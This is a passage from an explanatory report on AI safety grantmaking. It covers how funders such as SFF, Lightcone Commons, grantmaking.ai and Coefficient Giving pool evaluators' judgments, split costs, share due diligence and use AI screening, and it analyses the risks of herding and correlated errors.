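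The 2021 software had a similar weakness. By default, it treated the value of each extra dollar as falling in a straight line from the first dollar to the last useful one. If an applicant persuaded an evaluator that it could use $1m, the 500,000th dollar still had half the value of the first. Funding an equally good applicant who asked for $100,000 would look like a poor use of money much sooner. Evaluators could adjust for this, but they didn't adjust enough. Twelve people using the same tool can therefore all favour applicants who ask for a lot.

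Stein-Perlman also complained that evaluators lacked information that professional grantmakers have, and gave too little thought to whether other funders would support the same projects anyway. He still guessed that SFF's grants achieved more than half the value that a better system could get from the same budget. He also liked the basic idea, because it funds the projects that look best from each of several perspectives without the funder ever handing over much power.

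SFF's organisers replied with corrections. Evaluators did divide up the applications, using tools in the software. They had to skim about 200 proposals, up from about 120 the year before, but the required work was otherwise the same. The bug that had made the skimming task impossible to complete affected three proposals, and the organisers fixed it within a day of hearing about it. They found one note that the software had reverted and three that it had cut short, and offered to restore them. They defended the long application form, arguing that a shorter one would attract more careless applications. They did not dispute that evaluators were short of time.

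Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has been an SFF evaluator four times, considered Stein-Perlman's specific criticisms valid but took a more positive view overall. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), he wrote that nobody could keep track of over 200 applications and that the process "was clearly breaking down". He had consistently spent more than 30 hours on a round, sometimes several times more, and still felt badly short of time, even though he already knew many of the applicants.

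### Separate lists from similar minds

Even with unlimited time, evaluators can make the same mistakes if they think alike. Mowshowitz wrote an account of his first round, in 2021, and still finds much of it highly relevant. In it, he praised the other evaluators for their honesty and care, but thought most of them reasoned within the framework of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Although SFF has no formal link with effective altruism, most of the $9.6m went to organisations whose applications carried the movement's name or branding.

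Only one other evaluator shared many of his doubts about the movement. The rest listened, and some arguments changed how they allocated money, but he felt that the two of them had failed to get their central points across. He thought applicants did best if they knew the right people and their work fitted a familiar story about how to have an impact.

This is one participant's account, and he was a critic of the movement, but no way of combining rankings can fix the problem he describes. Turn-taking lets a minority of evaluators fund projects that the majority would not, but it doesn't help when nobody on the panel knows how to appreciate a project.

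SFF has since brought in evaluators from other circles. In 2025, its Fairness Track included Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who studies the ethics of AI, but that track directed only 5% of the money that year and 13% in 2026. The Freedom Track, which directed far more, included Mowshowitz in 2025. This gave one critic of the 2021 consensus more influence, but having three people direct so much money also concentrates influence in a new way.

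### Why funders wait for each other

The S-process began as a way for one funder to use several evaluators. With several funders, each may hold back in the hope that another will pay.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have $100,000, and a laboratory needs $100,000. Both think the laboratory would do 150 units of good. Each also has favourite projects that would do 100 units of good with $100,000, but that the other doesn't value at all. If both offer to fund the laboratory, they split the cost. The table shows how much good Ana and Ben each think is done, with Ana's figure first.

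| | Ben offers | Ben waits |
|---|---|---|
| Ana offers | 200, 200 | 150, 250 |
| Ana waits | 250, 150 | 100, 100 |

If Ana knew that Ben would never pay, she would pay alone, because that gives her 150 rather than 100. But if she waits and he pays, she gets 250. So Ana tries to convince Ben that she won't pay, and he does the same to her.

If neither funder knows what the other will do, each could offer with some probability. The only probability that gives neither a reason to change is one half, because offering and waiting are then each worth 175 on average. The laboratory gets nothing a quarter of the time, although each funder would have been willing to pay for it alone. Agreeing to split the cost would have been worth 200 to each.

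Ana and Ben agree about the laboratory, but they need a rule for dividing the cost. Sharing verdicts wouldn't solve this problem and could make it worse, because the more certain Ben is that Ana likes the laboratory, the more tempted he is to wait for her to fund it.

### How Lightcone Commons splits the bill

In *Lightcone Commons*, Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone Infrastructure had helped build SFF's software, announced a platform with such a rule. Anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year could join. Funders committed nothing in advance and could leave at any time before locking in their grants.

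Each funder and evaluator submits a funding order, listing where the money should go first, at what point a second project becomes equally good, and so on until the money runs out. Funders can include evaluators as well as projects in their orders. For example, a funder might let Alice direct the money until her next recommendation is only as good as Bob's, and then split the rest between them.

If two funders want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their total budgets for the round. In the launch post's example, one funder (here called Ana) would pay up to $100,000 and another (Ben) would pay up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000, and Ben pays the remaining $50,000.

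| Total budgets | Ana pays | Ben pays |
|---|---|---|
| Ana $1m, Ben $3m | $25,000 | $75,000 + $50,000 = $125,000 |
| Equal | $50,000 | $50,000 + $50,000 = $100,000 |
| Ana $3m, Ben $1m | $75,000 | $25,000 + $50,000 = $75,000 |

The project gets $150,000 in every case. Ana and Ben can avoid the standoff without agreeing on how good the project is or why.

The rule still leaves some incentive to hold back. In the first row, Ana pays $25,000. If she claimed she would give at most $60,000, she would pay a quarter of that, $15,000, and Ben would cover the rest. The project would still get $150,000, and Ana would have $10,000 more for her own favourites. She could also reduce her share of every grant by keeping part of her budget off the platform.

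The main safeguard against gaming is that other people would notice. Mowshowitz thinks participants can game the system to some extent, but not without making it obvious. Lightcone Commons describes the rule as "good enough". Whenever a funder changes a budget or order at the end of a round, the others may respond, and nothing is final until everyone approves. A funder who fails to pay within two months may not take part again. These rules suit a small group whose members expect to meet again, but they may work less well with many new donors who give once.

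Tallinn used another method to stop funders from waiting. According to Manifund, he tentatively pledged $10m to the first round on the condition that other funders also put in $10m. Each of those funders then knew that staying out might cost the round some of Tallinn's money.

### Changes from SFF's rounds

Lightcone Commons kept most of the S-process but removed several requirements that had overloaded evaluators. Evaluators don't have to look at every application, attend meetings or talk to each other, and they may stick to subjects they know. Applications have four required parts. A project doesn't need a speculation grant first, although invited "direct grantors" can make quick grants on their own and get their money back if the project wins funding in the next round. The software no longer gives matching pledges special treatment.

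Specialists should make better-informed judgments, but fewer people will look at each application. Fifteen evaluators who each cover a third of the applications provide only five opinions per application on average, and an application outside everybody's field may get none. SFF, by contrast, has in the past assigned at least one person to investigate every application in the round.

The platform makes it much easier to rely on an evaluator than to judge projects directly. Habryka suggested funders allow about 10 hours to decide which evaluators to trust, or about 50 hours to build their own list of grants. Funders who bring an evaluator they already trust might need only two or three hours. Busy donors will probably delegate, so the number of independent judgments will depend on how many different evaluators they choose. Several of the available evaluators also serve SFF.

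Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, or less for some large funders. If fifteen evaluators directed all of a $45m round at the full rate, they would earn $60,000 each on average. These fees could attract good people and reward careful work, since funders can read the evaluations before choosing whom to trust. They also give evaluators a reason to recommend what funders already like.

### Does showing everyone's ranking restore herding?

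By default, all funders and evaluators on the platform can see each evaluator's funding order, so an evaluator can read the others' orders before writing their own. Evaluators can restrict who sees their longer explanations, though the default encourages openness. In later rounds, they will also see earlier comments on an applicant. Funders, evaluators and direct grantors can see the applications, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*.

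The medical reviewers in the Harvard experiments changed nearly half their scores after seeing a range of numbers from strangers. Evaluators who see a full ranking by someone they admire may well do the same. They may also not want to look foolish to funders who could give them money to direct.

Bill-splitting makes some copying less harmful. Suppose five evaluators each direct $100,000, and one of them thinks a project deserves up to $100,000. If the other four copy that judgment, the project still gets $100,000. Each evaluator pays $20,000 and has $80,000 left for other projects. With ordinary separate funds, the four copied grants might have given the project far more than it could use.

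The benefit disappears if evaluators copy each other's whole list. Their remaining money then goes to the same second and third choices, and the five spend $500,000 as one person would. Copying omissions does the most damage. If an evaluator drops an unusual project because nobody else has ranked it, nobody will fund it under any cost-sharing rule.

Open rankings have some advantages over sealed ones. An evaluator who sees that nobody has ranked a good project learns that it needs help. Another may notice a factual mistake and correct it before it costs $200,000. Although open rankings may encourage herding, they also make it harder for evaluators to save money by understating their support and waiting for others to fund a project.

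Evaluators on the platform don't have to agree. They can work alone, and funders and evaluators can't block each other's grants. Stubborn evaluators can still fund an unpopular project if some funder trusts them with money. Whether less stubborn evaluators keep their own opinions depends on their habits and on when they look at the rankings.

Mowshowitz had worried that taking part could damage his own and other evaluators' thinking. His experience at SFF made him less worried, though he planned to stay alert. He was more concerned about new donors. Without such a platform, he expected them to give to safe, well-known choices or to cautious regranting organisations that "make correlated mistakes". Fifteen evaluators who influence each other somewhat may still be an improvement on that.

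By mid-November 2026, the first round's funders had decided their grants. Shortly before, Lightcone Commons had estimated the round at about $45m, much more than the $15m to $25m Habryka had expected. Manifold Markets, which runs a website for betting on future events, announced that several funders had decided to give it a combined $275,000.

The amounts alone don't show whether evaluators copied each other, because the bill-splitting rule divides a project's cost the same way whether or not its supporters agreed independently.

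## Shared applications, due diligence and AI screening

Evaluators on Lightcone Commons save work by sharing applications, but they also share rankings, which encourages them to copy each other's judgments. A typical grant file contains both kinds of material, so a funder who wants to share a file needs to know which parts others can safely rely on.

### Facts, testimony and verdicts

Besides facts and verdicts, a grant file contains testimony, which is what someone says about the applicant from experience, for example in a reference.

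| In the file | Kind | What happens when several funders rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status, accounts, budget | Fact | Each saves a check, and all are misled if it is wrong |
| Grants from other funders | Fact | They avoid paying twice, but may treat the grant as a recommendation |
| A former supervisor's reference | Testimony | One person's view can sound like several people's |
| An account of a past dispute | Testimony | They may all hear only one side |
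| A score or ranking | Verdict | It can replace their own assessment |
| A rejection | Verdict | They may never look at the project |

The formula for the effective number of judges shows how much the difference matters. Suppose five funders' errors are independent at first, with 2% of the variance coming from wrong facts, 28% from misleading testimony, and the rest from the funders' own judgment. If the funders then get either the facts or the testimony from a common source, the correlation between their errors will equal that part's share of the variance.

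| What the five funders share | Error correlation | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 5 |
| Facts | 0.02 | 4.6 |
| Facts and testimony | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Facts, testimony and verdicts | 1 | 1 |

The percentages are invented, but the order is probably right for most grants. Five people who look up a charity's registration will nearly always find the same thing, so they lose little if only one of them does it. The others can spend some of the time they save on judging the project.

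A wrong fact is also easier to correct than a wrong judgment. If one funder notices that a charity lost its registration in March, the other four can confirm it in the register within minutes, but they have no similar way to check one funder's view that everyone has overrated a project.

Even records of simple facts can be incomplete or out of date. Manifund's *Trace* is a database of AI safety grants compiled from public sources, which a funder might use to see who already has money. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, it estimates $47m in total giving but lists individual grants for only 9% of that. Manifund found that Coefficient Giving's public database leaves out a $160m grant that Coefficient announced in July 2026. Funders who relied on either source could all wrongly conclude that a well-funded organisation was short of money.

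### When a fact hints at a verdict

Some facts about an applicant can tempt reviewers to guess what another funder thought. *ACX Grants Results*, a post about the small grant programme run by Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how some reviewers did this with promising applicants. They assumed that anyone clever enough to attempt the project would know of a funder that suited it better, and had probably applied there too. They reasoned that if that funder had turned the applicant down, this was strong evidence against them, and if it hadn't, they wouldn't need the money, so the reviewers recommended rejection in either case.

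The reviewers inferred that the other funder had rejected the project, without having seen a rejection, because somebody had applied to a less obvious place. Alexander had no idea whether this reasoning was sound. If many funders reasoned this way, a good project could lose its chance everywhere simply by applying widely.

Testimony causes a similar problem when people repeat it without naming its source. Regrantors on Manifund give away budgets at their own discretion and explain their choices publicly. Joel Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, an AI safety group in Sydney, and wrote that his current view of the team was "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues, especially Nate Rush", according to Manifund. Because Becker disclosed this, a donor who hears both him and Rush praise Lyptus knows not to count their praise as two independent opinions.

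Choosing which facts to collect also influences the verdict. Suppose a shared form asks for a list of publications. One team has twelve papers, and another has none but has written software that forty researchers use every week. Five funders may read the form separately and weigh publications differently, but they will probably all prefer the first team, because the form didn't ask about software.

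Financial checks can also build in a judgment. A new organisation with two months of cash looks fragile next to one with two years of reserves, but it may also be where a grant would make the most difference. If a shared file reports only "financial health", it combines these considerations into a judgment about risk. Including the bank balance and monthly spending instead lets each funder decide what they mean.

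A well-chosen application question can prevent mistakes. One reader of grantmaking.ai's plans was doing AI safety research as a volunteer alongside a full-time job. A $5,000 grant would have been useless to this person, but enough money to leave the job would have been very useful. The team's answer was to state a minimum amount in the application. Any funder who sees that figure knows that a smaller grant would be wasted, but still has to judge whether the research is good.

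### grantmaking.ai's million-dollar test

grantmaking.ai set out to build a public data layer for the whole field, with a profile for every organisation, project and independent researcher looking for money. The team would fill in each profile from public sources. The people behind the project could then take it over and add how much cash they had left, what they were trying to raise and where else they had applied. Experienced reviewers and members of the public would add their opinions. The facts and the verdicts would thus appear on the same page.

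In summer 2026 the team tested the idea with a $1m round funded by the donor Anton Makiievskyi. It offered grants of $5,000 to $50,000, a size that large funders often find too expensive to evaluate. Applicants didn't need a legal entity, because Manifund would distribute the money.

Manifund lists three reviewers. Gavin Leech, who co-founded the research consultancy Arb Research, wanted critiques, tests of AI models and odd ideas that might turn out well. Ryan Kidd runs MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. Marcus Abramovitch is a trader and forecaster who has given more than $1.5m to charity. The priority deadline was 13 July, and the team aimed to finish by 28 July.

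| | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 581 | 100% |
| Screened out | 143 | 25% |
| Endorsed by reviewers | 91 | 16% |
| Funded | 33 | 6% |

The average grant was $30,303. At least 58 projects had a reviewer's endorsement but got nothing from the round. Funding them all at the average size would have cost about $1.8m more. The strongest argument for a shared database is that other donors can easily find these projects through their public profiles. In a private round, only the reviewers would have known about them.

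But the endorsements are the judgments of only three reviewers. A busy donor will look at the 58 endorsed projects long before the roughly 350 that the reviewers neither endorsed nor screened out. If all three reviewers undervalued some kind of work, the database will pass their mistake on to donors.

The round also collected information that other funders could use. Applicants agreed to update their pages if they received money elsewhere while the round was open, which would help prevent two funders from paying for the same thing. Grantees promised to post public progress reports every quarter. If they do, funders can learn from each other's small grants, although the reports won't show what the rejected applicants might have achieved.

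The team originally planned to publish every application, review and decision, but ended up letting applicants keep sensitive details private and letting reviewers submit private reviews and scores as well as public comments. The team also set aside $100,000 of the budget for the best commenters to give away. That gave outsiders a good reason to investigate projects and let the team spot people with good judgment whom no funder had hired.

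When the round opened, a commenter called Ethan warned that reviewers might anchor on the first few comments or on famous names, giving them too much weight. He suggested collecting everyone's initial views in private and comparing them with their views after reading the discussion. This would show when public debate improved decisions and "when it just creates herding".

The team agreed. It had considered hiding private reviews and scores from the other reviewers but decided against it for this round, though it might hide them in future. "Private" reviews were therefore hidden from the public but visible to the other two reviewers, the people most likely to be influenced by them. The medical reviewers in the Harvard experiments often changed their scores after seeing anonymous scores, whereas Leech, Kidd and Abramovitch knew whose scores they were reading.

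This doesn't mean they copied each other. With 581 applications and two weeks between the priority deadline and the target date, reading a colleague's notes may have been the only way to get through them all. But we can't tell from the endorsements how many independent opinions each project received. We would know if they had recorded their first impressions.

The team had hoped to give away about $1m a month if the first round went well. In a retrospective published on 14 August, it said it had "many ideas for the future" but would need time to settle its plans, according to Manifund. By November it had not announced a second round.

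### Passing on applications

Funders can also send a whole application to somebody else. Alexander did this in his first grant round when another organisation was a better match. Lightcone Commons does it on a larger scale, taking in applications from Manifund, grantmaking.ai and the Long-Term Future Fund. It emailed applicants whose files it imported to explain how to edit the text. These applicants reach a new group of funders without filling in another form.

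Imported applications can reveal very different things about a project, depending on their source. The Long-Term Future Fund forwarded its applications because it was closing, so the unfunded ones had usually not been rejected by anyone. But grantmaking.ai had finished its round before Lightcone Commons' evaluators made their recommendations, so an evaluator who looked up an unfunded applicant on grantmaking.ai could see that three reviewers had passed over it, and perhaps that they had not endorsed it either.

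An imported application also still reflects what the original form asked for. grantmaking.ai's applicants were asking for at most $50,000, so some may have described a smaller project than the one they most wanted to do. Unless they revised their applications, evaluators with much more money would be judging the smaller plan. The option to edit helps, but only applicants who notice the email and understand the new funders will use it well.

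### Sharing the checks

Foundations have begun to share due diligence tools. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an original backer of the AI Safety Fund, built Grant Guardian, a free AI tool that assesses the finances of possible grantees. Staff at nearly 200 grantmakers were using it, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Foundations Are Using AI to Vet Grantees* (2025).

The foundations share a tool, but each runs its own check, so two foundations interested in the same charity both do the work. They will still get the same wrong answer if the tool misreads a certain kind of account. Sharing the finished check would save more time and add little risk, provided somebody dated it and attached the documents.

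Lightcone Commons comes closer to that. Funders can send their money through its nonprofit, which does the final due diligence and paperwork once for all the funders splitting a grant. The platform's 3% fee, or $900 on a $30,000 grant, includes this service. Funders pay the fee whether or not they use the service, so most have little reason to repeat the work.

Neither organisation has published how many hours this saves. The saving depends on how often funders consider the same applicants. If five funders would each spend six hours checking the same laboratory, one shared check saves 24 hours, but sharing saves nothing if each funder is checking a different one.

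### What AI already does in AI safety grantmaking

Funders now use AI at several points between the application and the grant. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new AI safety organisations. According to Manifund, it automatically filters out submissions that are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI or that appear to be AI-generated. Screening for relevance is close to an eligibility check, but screening for AI-generated text relies on a guess about how someone wrote it. That could exclude a founder with a good idea who sensibly used a chatbot because their English is poor.

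One organiser of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) estimated that the fund used AI in five to ten ways in its 2026 round. One AI tool compared evaluators' notes with a checklist of seven features that had made past notes useful, and suggested improvements. The checklist was optional, though one evaluator seems to have thought it was compulsory. Lightcone Commons dropped the checklist and lets its evaluators work out their own methods, giving them AI tools and a generous budget for using them. Its screening team reads and labels each application first, so all the evaluators start with the same labels.

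Tools that check facts carry very different risks from tools that judge quality. If an AI tool reports that a proposal has no budget, anyone can verify it. But summarising a forty-page proposal in five sentences requires a judgment about what matters, and an evaluator with 200 proposals to skim is unlikely to notice what the summary omits.

### Trials of AI screening

The published trials come from outside AI safety. MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social entrepreneurs, tested a system based on GPT-4 with reviewers who ranged from beginners to veterans. Wagh and Hanna, in *The Future of Grant-Making*, report that the system was most reliable at checking basic eligibility, such as whether a proposal included all the required parts or covered the right region. The system didn't make reviewers much faster. Experienced reviewers used it selectively, while beginners made more consistent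 decisions with its help.

The trial used GPT-4, which dates from 2023, so it is a poor guide to what AI can do now. Its finding that beginners became more consistent is still important. They may have become better judges by making fewer careless mistakes, or they may have all taken the same advice, which would make their errors more correlated. Anyone who measured only how often reviewers agreed would see either change as an improvement.

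Stanford Impact Labs, which funds research on social problems, went further and let AI rank proposals. It gets more than 70 short proposals a year. Academics, practitioners and staff normally cut these to about 15, which go to specialists. In its trial, several AI agents analysed each proposal and reviewed the relevant literature. Another agent then made more than a thousand comparisons between pairs of proposals, and a formula used for ranking chess players turned the results into a ranked list.

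The whole exercise took two days and cost about $200 (roughly $3 a proposal), compared with about $3,000 (roughly $43 a proposal) for the usual process, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*. On more than 200 applications from the previous four years, the AI ranking was as good as the human reviewers at picking out the proposals the organisation went on to fund.

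This is in one respect more impressive than it sounds, because the comparison favoured the human reviewers. A proposal normally had to get past them to have any chance of a grant. However, the comparison tests only whether AI can predict the organisation's choices. If the organisation has always undervalued a certain kind of research, the best-scoring AI will be one that undervalues it too. Nobody knows how the proposals that only the AI rated highly would have turned out.

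Stanford Impact Labs also tried the system in its latest funding cycle. Reviewers assessed the proposals as usual, and the people making the decision saw the AI reports only towards the end. The reports included points that the reviewers had missed, and influenced some of the closest decisions. Because the reviewers had already given their opinions, the reports added to those opinions without replacing them. An organisation that used the AI to make the first cut would save much more money but lose that advantage.

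The AI and the human reviewers chose slightly different shortlists, and early analysis suggests that the AI may have affected some fields or methods more than others. The organisation has not worked out whether this is bias or better judgment. It plans to share the system publicly. A single funder may find some new bias worth accepting for a cheap second opinion, but if fifty funders adopt the same system, researchers in a field it is biased against will face that bias at all of them.

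### How a better tool can make things worse

A shared tool can do harm even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved this in their 2021 paper *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, using a model of firms that hire from the same pool of candidates. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The model also applies to funders.

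Suppose there are three projects, one good and two worthless, and two funders who can each support one. The funders choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked project on its list still available. A funder can make its own list or use one made by an AI tool.

| Where the good project ends up | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a funder's own list | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| On the AI tool's list | 60% | 20% | 20% |

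The tool is better for a funder acting alone. But if both funders use it, they fund its first and second choices, so the good project gets money 80% of the time.

If the two funders make their lists independently, the first picks the good project 50% of the time. When it doesn't, the second picks the good project if it ranked that project first (50%) or second behind the worthless project the first funder has already picked (15%). The chance that one of them picks the good project is therefore 50% + 50% × 65%, or 82.5%.

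| | Good project gets money | Each funder's chance of being the one to fund it |
|---|---|---|
| Both make their own lists | 82.5% | 41.25% each |
| One uses the tool | 85.5% | 47.5% with the tool, 38% without |
| Both use the tool | 80% | 40% each |

Two funders who want an impressive record will both adopt the tool. Adopting it raises a funder's chance of success from 41.25% to 47.5% if the other funder doesn't use it, and from 38% to 40% if the other does. They both end up at 40%, below the 41.25% they would have had without the tool.

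Hiring firms can easily fall into this trap because they compete for good candidates. Philanthropists can avoid it if they care more about whether a good project gets funded than about who funds it. In that case, they should want exactly one of them to use the tool. To arrange that, they need to tell each other which tools they use, which they can do without revealing any verdicts.

The harm in this example is small, and a good enough tool would remove it. If the tool put the good project first or second 90% of the time, two funders who both used it would do better than two who judged for themselves. Funders need to know whether the tool is better than several people judging separately, which is a much higher standard than being better than one of them. The Stanford trial, like most trials of this kind, tested only against the lower standard.

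### One filter for everybody

A tool can do more damage when it rejects applications before anyone reads them. Suppose the funders in the earlier example, who each wrongly reject a good project 60% of the time, add an AI filter that wrongly removes 10% of good projects.

| Chance that a good project gets nothing | 5 funders | 10 funders |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 8% | 0.6% |
| A separate filter for each funder, with independent errors | 11% | 1.2% |
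| One filter for all of them | 17% | 10.5% |

If all funders use the same filter and it wrongly rejects one in ten good projects, a good project has at least a 10% chance of being rejected by every funder, however many there are. Each funder who tests the filter may find that error rate acceptable, because the problem arises only when they all use it. They can reduce the risk by having people read a random sample of the applications it rejects.

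Evidence on language models suggests that the middle row of the table is optimistic in assuming that different filters make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question had three wrong answers, two models picking among them at random would match only a third of the time.

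Models from the same company tended to make more of the same mistakes, so it helps somewhat if funders use different suppliers. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The researchers also studied models screening CVs, a task closer to grantmaking than a quiz is.

That year, Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. When one model graded the work of others, it gave higher marks to models that resembled it. An applicant who drafts a proposal with the same model that a funder uses for screening might therefore gain an unfair advantage, though the study tested answers to questions, not grant proposals.

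Both studies used models that are now far behind the best. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so funders who share one may share fewer errors in total, even if the remaining errors overlap more across models. Nobody knows how much these errors overlap on AI safety proposals. A group of funders could find out fairly cheaply by running several models on the same few hundred old applications and checking whether the models reject the same ones. People would still need to read those applications, because several models may reject a project for the same good reason.

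## Donor forums, advisers and people who serve several funders

Funders who use different application forms and different AI tools can still get their opinions from the same people. A donor hears about a project at dinner, an adviser recommends it to six clients, or a grantmaker calls a friend at another foundation to ask how an old grant turned out. In these conversations people say things they wouldn't write down. But the listener often can't tell fact from opinion, or find out whose opinion it was originally.

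| Channel | What passes between funders | What outsiders can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Funding circle | Proposals, questions, news of who is giving | Some of the grants |
| Donor dinner or summit | Introductions, enthusiasm, doubts | Very little |
| Adviser to large donors | Recommendations, reasons, private information about grantees | Grants that the donor or grantee announces |
| Call between grantmakers | References, pending grants, warnings | Nothing |
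| Shared board or panel seat | Knowledge of applicants, research priorities | The members' names |

### A funding circle and some dinners

In a funding circle, several donors look at the same proposals, but each decides what to give. Catalyze Impact, which helps people start AI safety organisations, was recruiting members for one in late 2024. Its *AI Safety Seed Funding Network* explains how a round works.

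1. Catalyze presents three to six proposals, mostly from teams in its own training programme.
2. Members, who can each give at least $15,000 a year, spend 2 to 10 hours on the round.
3. Each member chooses what to fund or defers to an independent regrantor who knows the field. Nobody has to give anything.

The circle aims to provide the $50,000 to $300,000 that a new organisation needs to start. A member who spends two hours on six proposals has 20 minutes for each, which leaves little time for independent checks. Catalyze has also done most of the selecting before members see anything. If ten members then defer to the same regrantor, the circle decides as one funder would.

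Eleven organisations went through the programme in the winter of 2024/25, and Catalyze reported that members of its funding network had given some of them their first funding. There is no public record of how many members backed each team or whether they discussed the teams with each other first. Very little is public about other groups of AI safety donors.

Dinners leave even less of a record, and the best-documented ones were about farm animals. Fortune (2026) reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Lewis Bollard, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on animal welfare, began holding informal dinners at AI companies to discuss factory farming with employees. Patel had offered to match $250,000 in donations to a campaign by the charity FarmKind. Other donors claimed the whole match in less than two days, and the campaign raised $2.3m. A trusted enthusiast can raise money quickly in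 these circles, and could presumably do so for a weak AI safety project as well as a strong one.

Longview Philanthropy says it has held a similar event on nuclear risk, a summit for philanthropists, including billionaires who have signed the Giving Pledge. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, by contrast, invites donors to discuss opportunities on a public website, where donors who arrive later can at least check who recommended a project first.

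### Coefficient Giving as an adviser

The most influential informal channel is probably Coefficient Giving's advice to other donors. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that she and Moskovitz had always intended Coefficient's research and recommendations to be "shared infrastructure" for donors with similar principles. Coefficient set up a team for this work in 2024. In 2025 it directed more than $200m from donors other than Good Ventures, more than twice as much as the year before (Berger 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*). That total covers all its causes, including global health.

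Coefficient Giving also seems to be advising a growing number of AI safety donors. In October 2025 it put the number at over 20 individuals. In May 2026 lukeprog wrote of "dozens of other AI safety funders", some of them able to give billions. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that Joe Huston would lead the team and expand its service for major philanthropists.

Coefficient Giving advises AI safety donors who plan to give at least $250,000 a year, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the advice is free. Every quarter or year, staff put together a portfolio of grants to suit the donor's interests. They also help the donor assess other opportunities, arrange meetings with experts, find co-funders and report on how the grants turned out. The donor makes the final decision and pays the grantee. Coefficient's job advertisement *Senior Advisor, GCR Partnerships* (GCR stands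 for global catastrophic risks) stresses that the work is "not fundraising for Coefficient's own vehicles".

### What "2 to 5 times" means

Coefficient estimated in its October 2025 article, *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, that it can point outside donors to opportunities "2-5x as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding". A marginal grant is one that only just qualifies for funding.

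The article doesn't show how Coefficient calculated the range, but one of its reasons is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a laboratory will take at most half its money from Good Ventures, and Good Ventures would gladly give more. Each dollar from another donor then allows Good Ventures to add a dollar. If money for the laboratory does v times as much good as a marginal grant, the outside dollar does v units of good directly. It also moves a Good Ventures dollar from a use worth 1 to a use worth v:

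value of the outside dollar = v + (v − 1) = 2v − 1

If v is 1.5, the outside dollar is worth 2, and if v is 3, it is worth 5. So the whole range could come from fairly ordinary differences between grants, combined with the laboratory's wish to have several funders.

We can therefore infer little from the estimate about whether Coefficient is a better judge than anyone else, because much of the advantage comes from whose money it is. A conservative think tank may need a conservative donor, and a European policy group may need a European one. The advantage should also shrink as outside donors become more common, because grantees will reach their limits on Good Ventures' money less often.

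Coefficient also estimates both sides of the comparison. If it undervalues a type of research, that research won't appear among its recommendations, and the mistake won't show up in the estimate. Even if the estimate is right, a new donor needs instead to compare Coefficient's recommendations with what the donor would have funded without them.

### Private knowledge, or one opinion in many cheque books

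On the favourable reading, Coefficient gives donors information they couldn't get elsewhere. lukeprog noted in his reply to Scott Alexander that an organisation that seems short of money may have just won a huge Coefficient grant that outsiders haven't heard about. A donor who can ask Coefficient avoids funding such an organisation in the mistaken belief that it's short of money. Coefficient can also help with adverse selection, the risk that a project is still looking for money because better-informed funders had good reasons to turn it down.

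The unfavourable reading is that dozens of donors are giving according to one organisation's judgment. When Good Ventures can't fund a project that Coefficient likes, Coefficient's advice can bring in other donors, but it doesn't help good projects that Coefficient has misjudged.

Suppose there are 100 good projects. Coefficient recognises 40 of them, and Good Ventures can fund only 30 of those. Outside donors have enough money to fund the rest, but they would first have to recognise them.

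| What the outside donors do | Good projects they add | Total funded |
|---|---|---|
| Follow Coefficient's advice | 10 | 40 |
| Judge alone and recognise 10% of the remaining 70 | 7 | 37 |
| Judge alone and recognise 20% | 14 | 44 |
| Judge alone and recognise 40%, as Coefficient does | 28 | 58 |

In this example, donors do better by following the advice unless they can recognise at least one in seven of the remaining good projects. An engineer with a few spare evenings might not manage that, and would probably fund more bad projects too. An experienced researcher might do much better alone, so the field loses most when people who could have judged for themselves rely on the advice.

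Donors don't have to accept every recommendation. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide, notes that funders usually know less about the field than grantmakers do and care more about whether a grant excites them personally. Those personal preferences add variety to funding decisions, although excitement isn't evidence that a project will work. Coefficient also refers donors to Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), and has said it is glad that both advise donors independently of it.

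Coefficient doesn't publish a list of the donors it advises or of what it recommends to each, so outsiders can't tell how far its influence extends beyond its own grants.

### Longview and other advisers

Longview Philanthropy has advised major donors since 2018 and concentrates on people rich enough to sign the Giving Pledge. It looks for projects that the largest donors are unlikely to fund fully, that need a donor from a particular country or background, or that would benefit from having more donors. Coefficient wants outside donors to fill much the same gaps. Longview's clients gain a second opinion if its staff judge for themselves which projects are good, but much less of one if the staff start from Coefficient's list of what Good Ventures can't fund.

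Longview Philanthropy introduces donors to experts, briefs them, and shares its current grant opportunities and the reasoning behind them. Donors who see the reasoning can judge more independently, because they can find a weak step and disagree. But Longview shares most of its reasoning only with clients. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* reports that the private fund of that name supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, and that Longview offers the report on its grants to potential donors of more than $100,000. Other funders can't use that report to check how far Longview's choices differ from Coefficient's.

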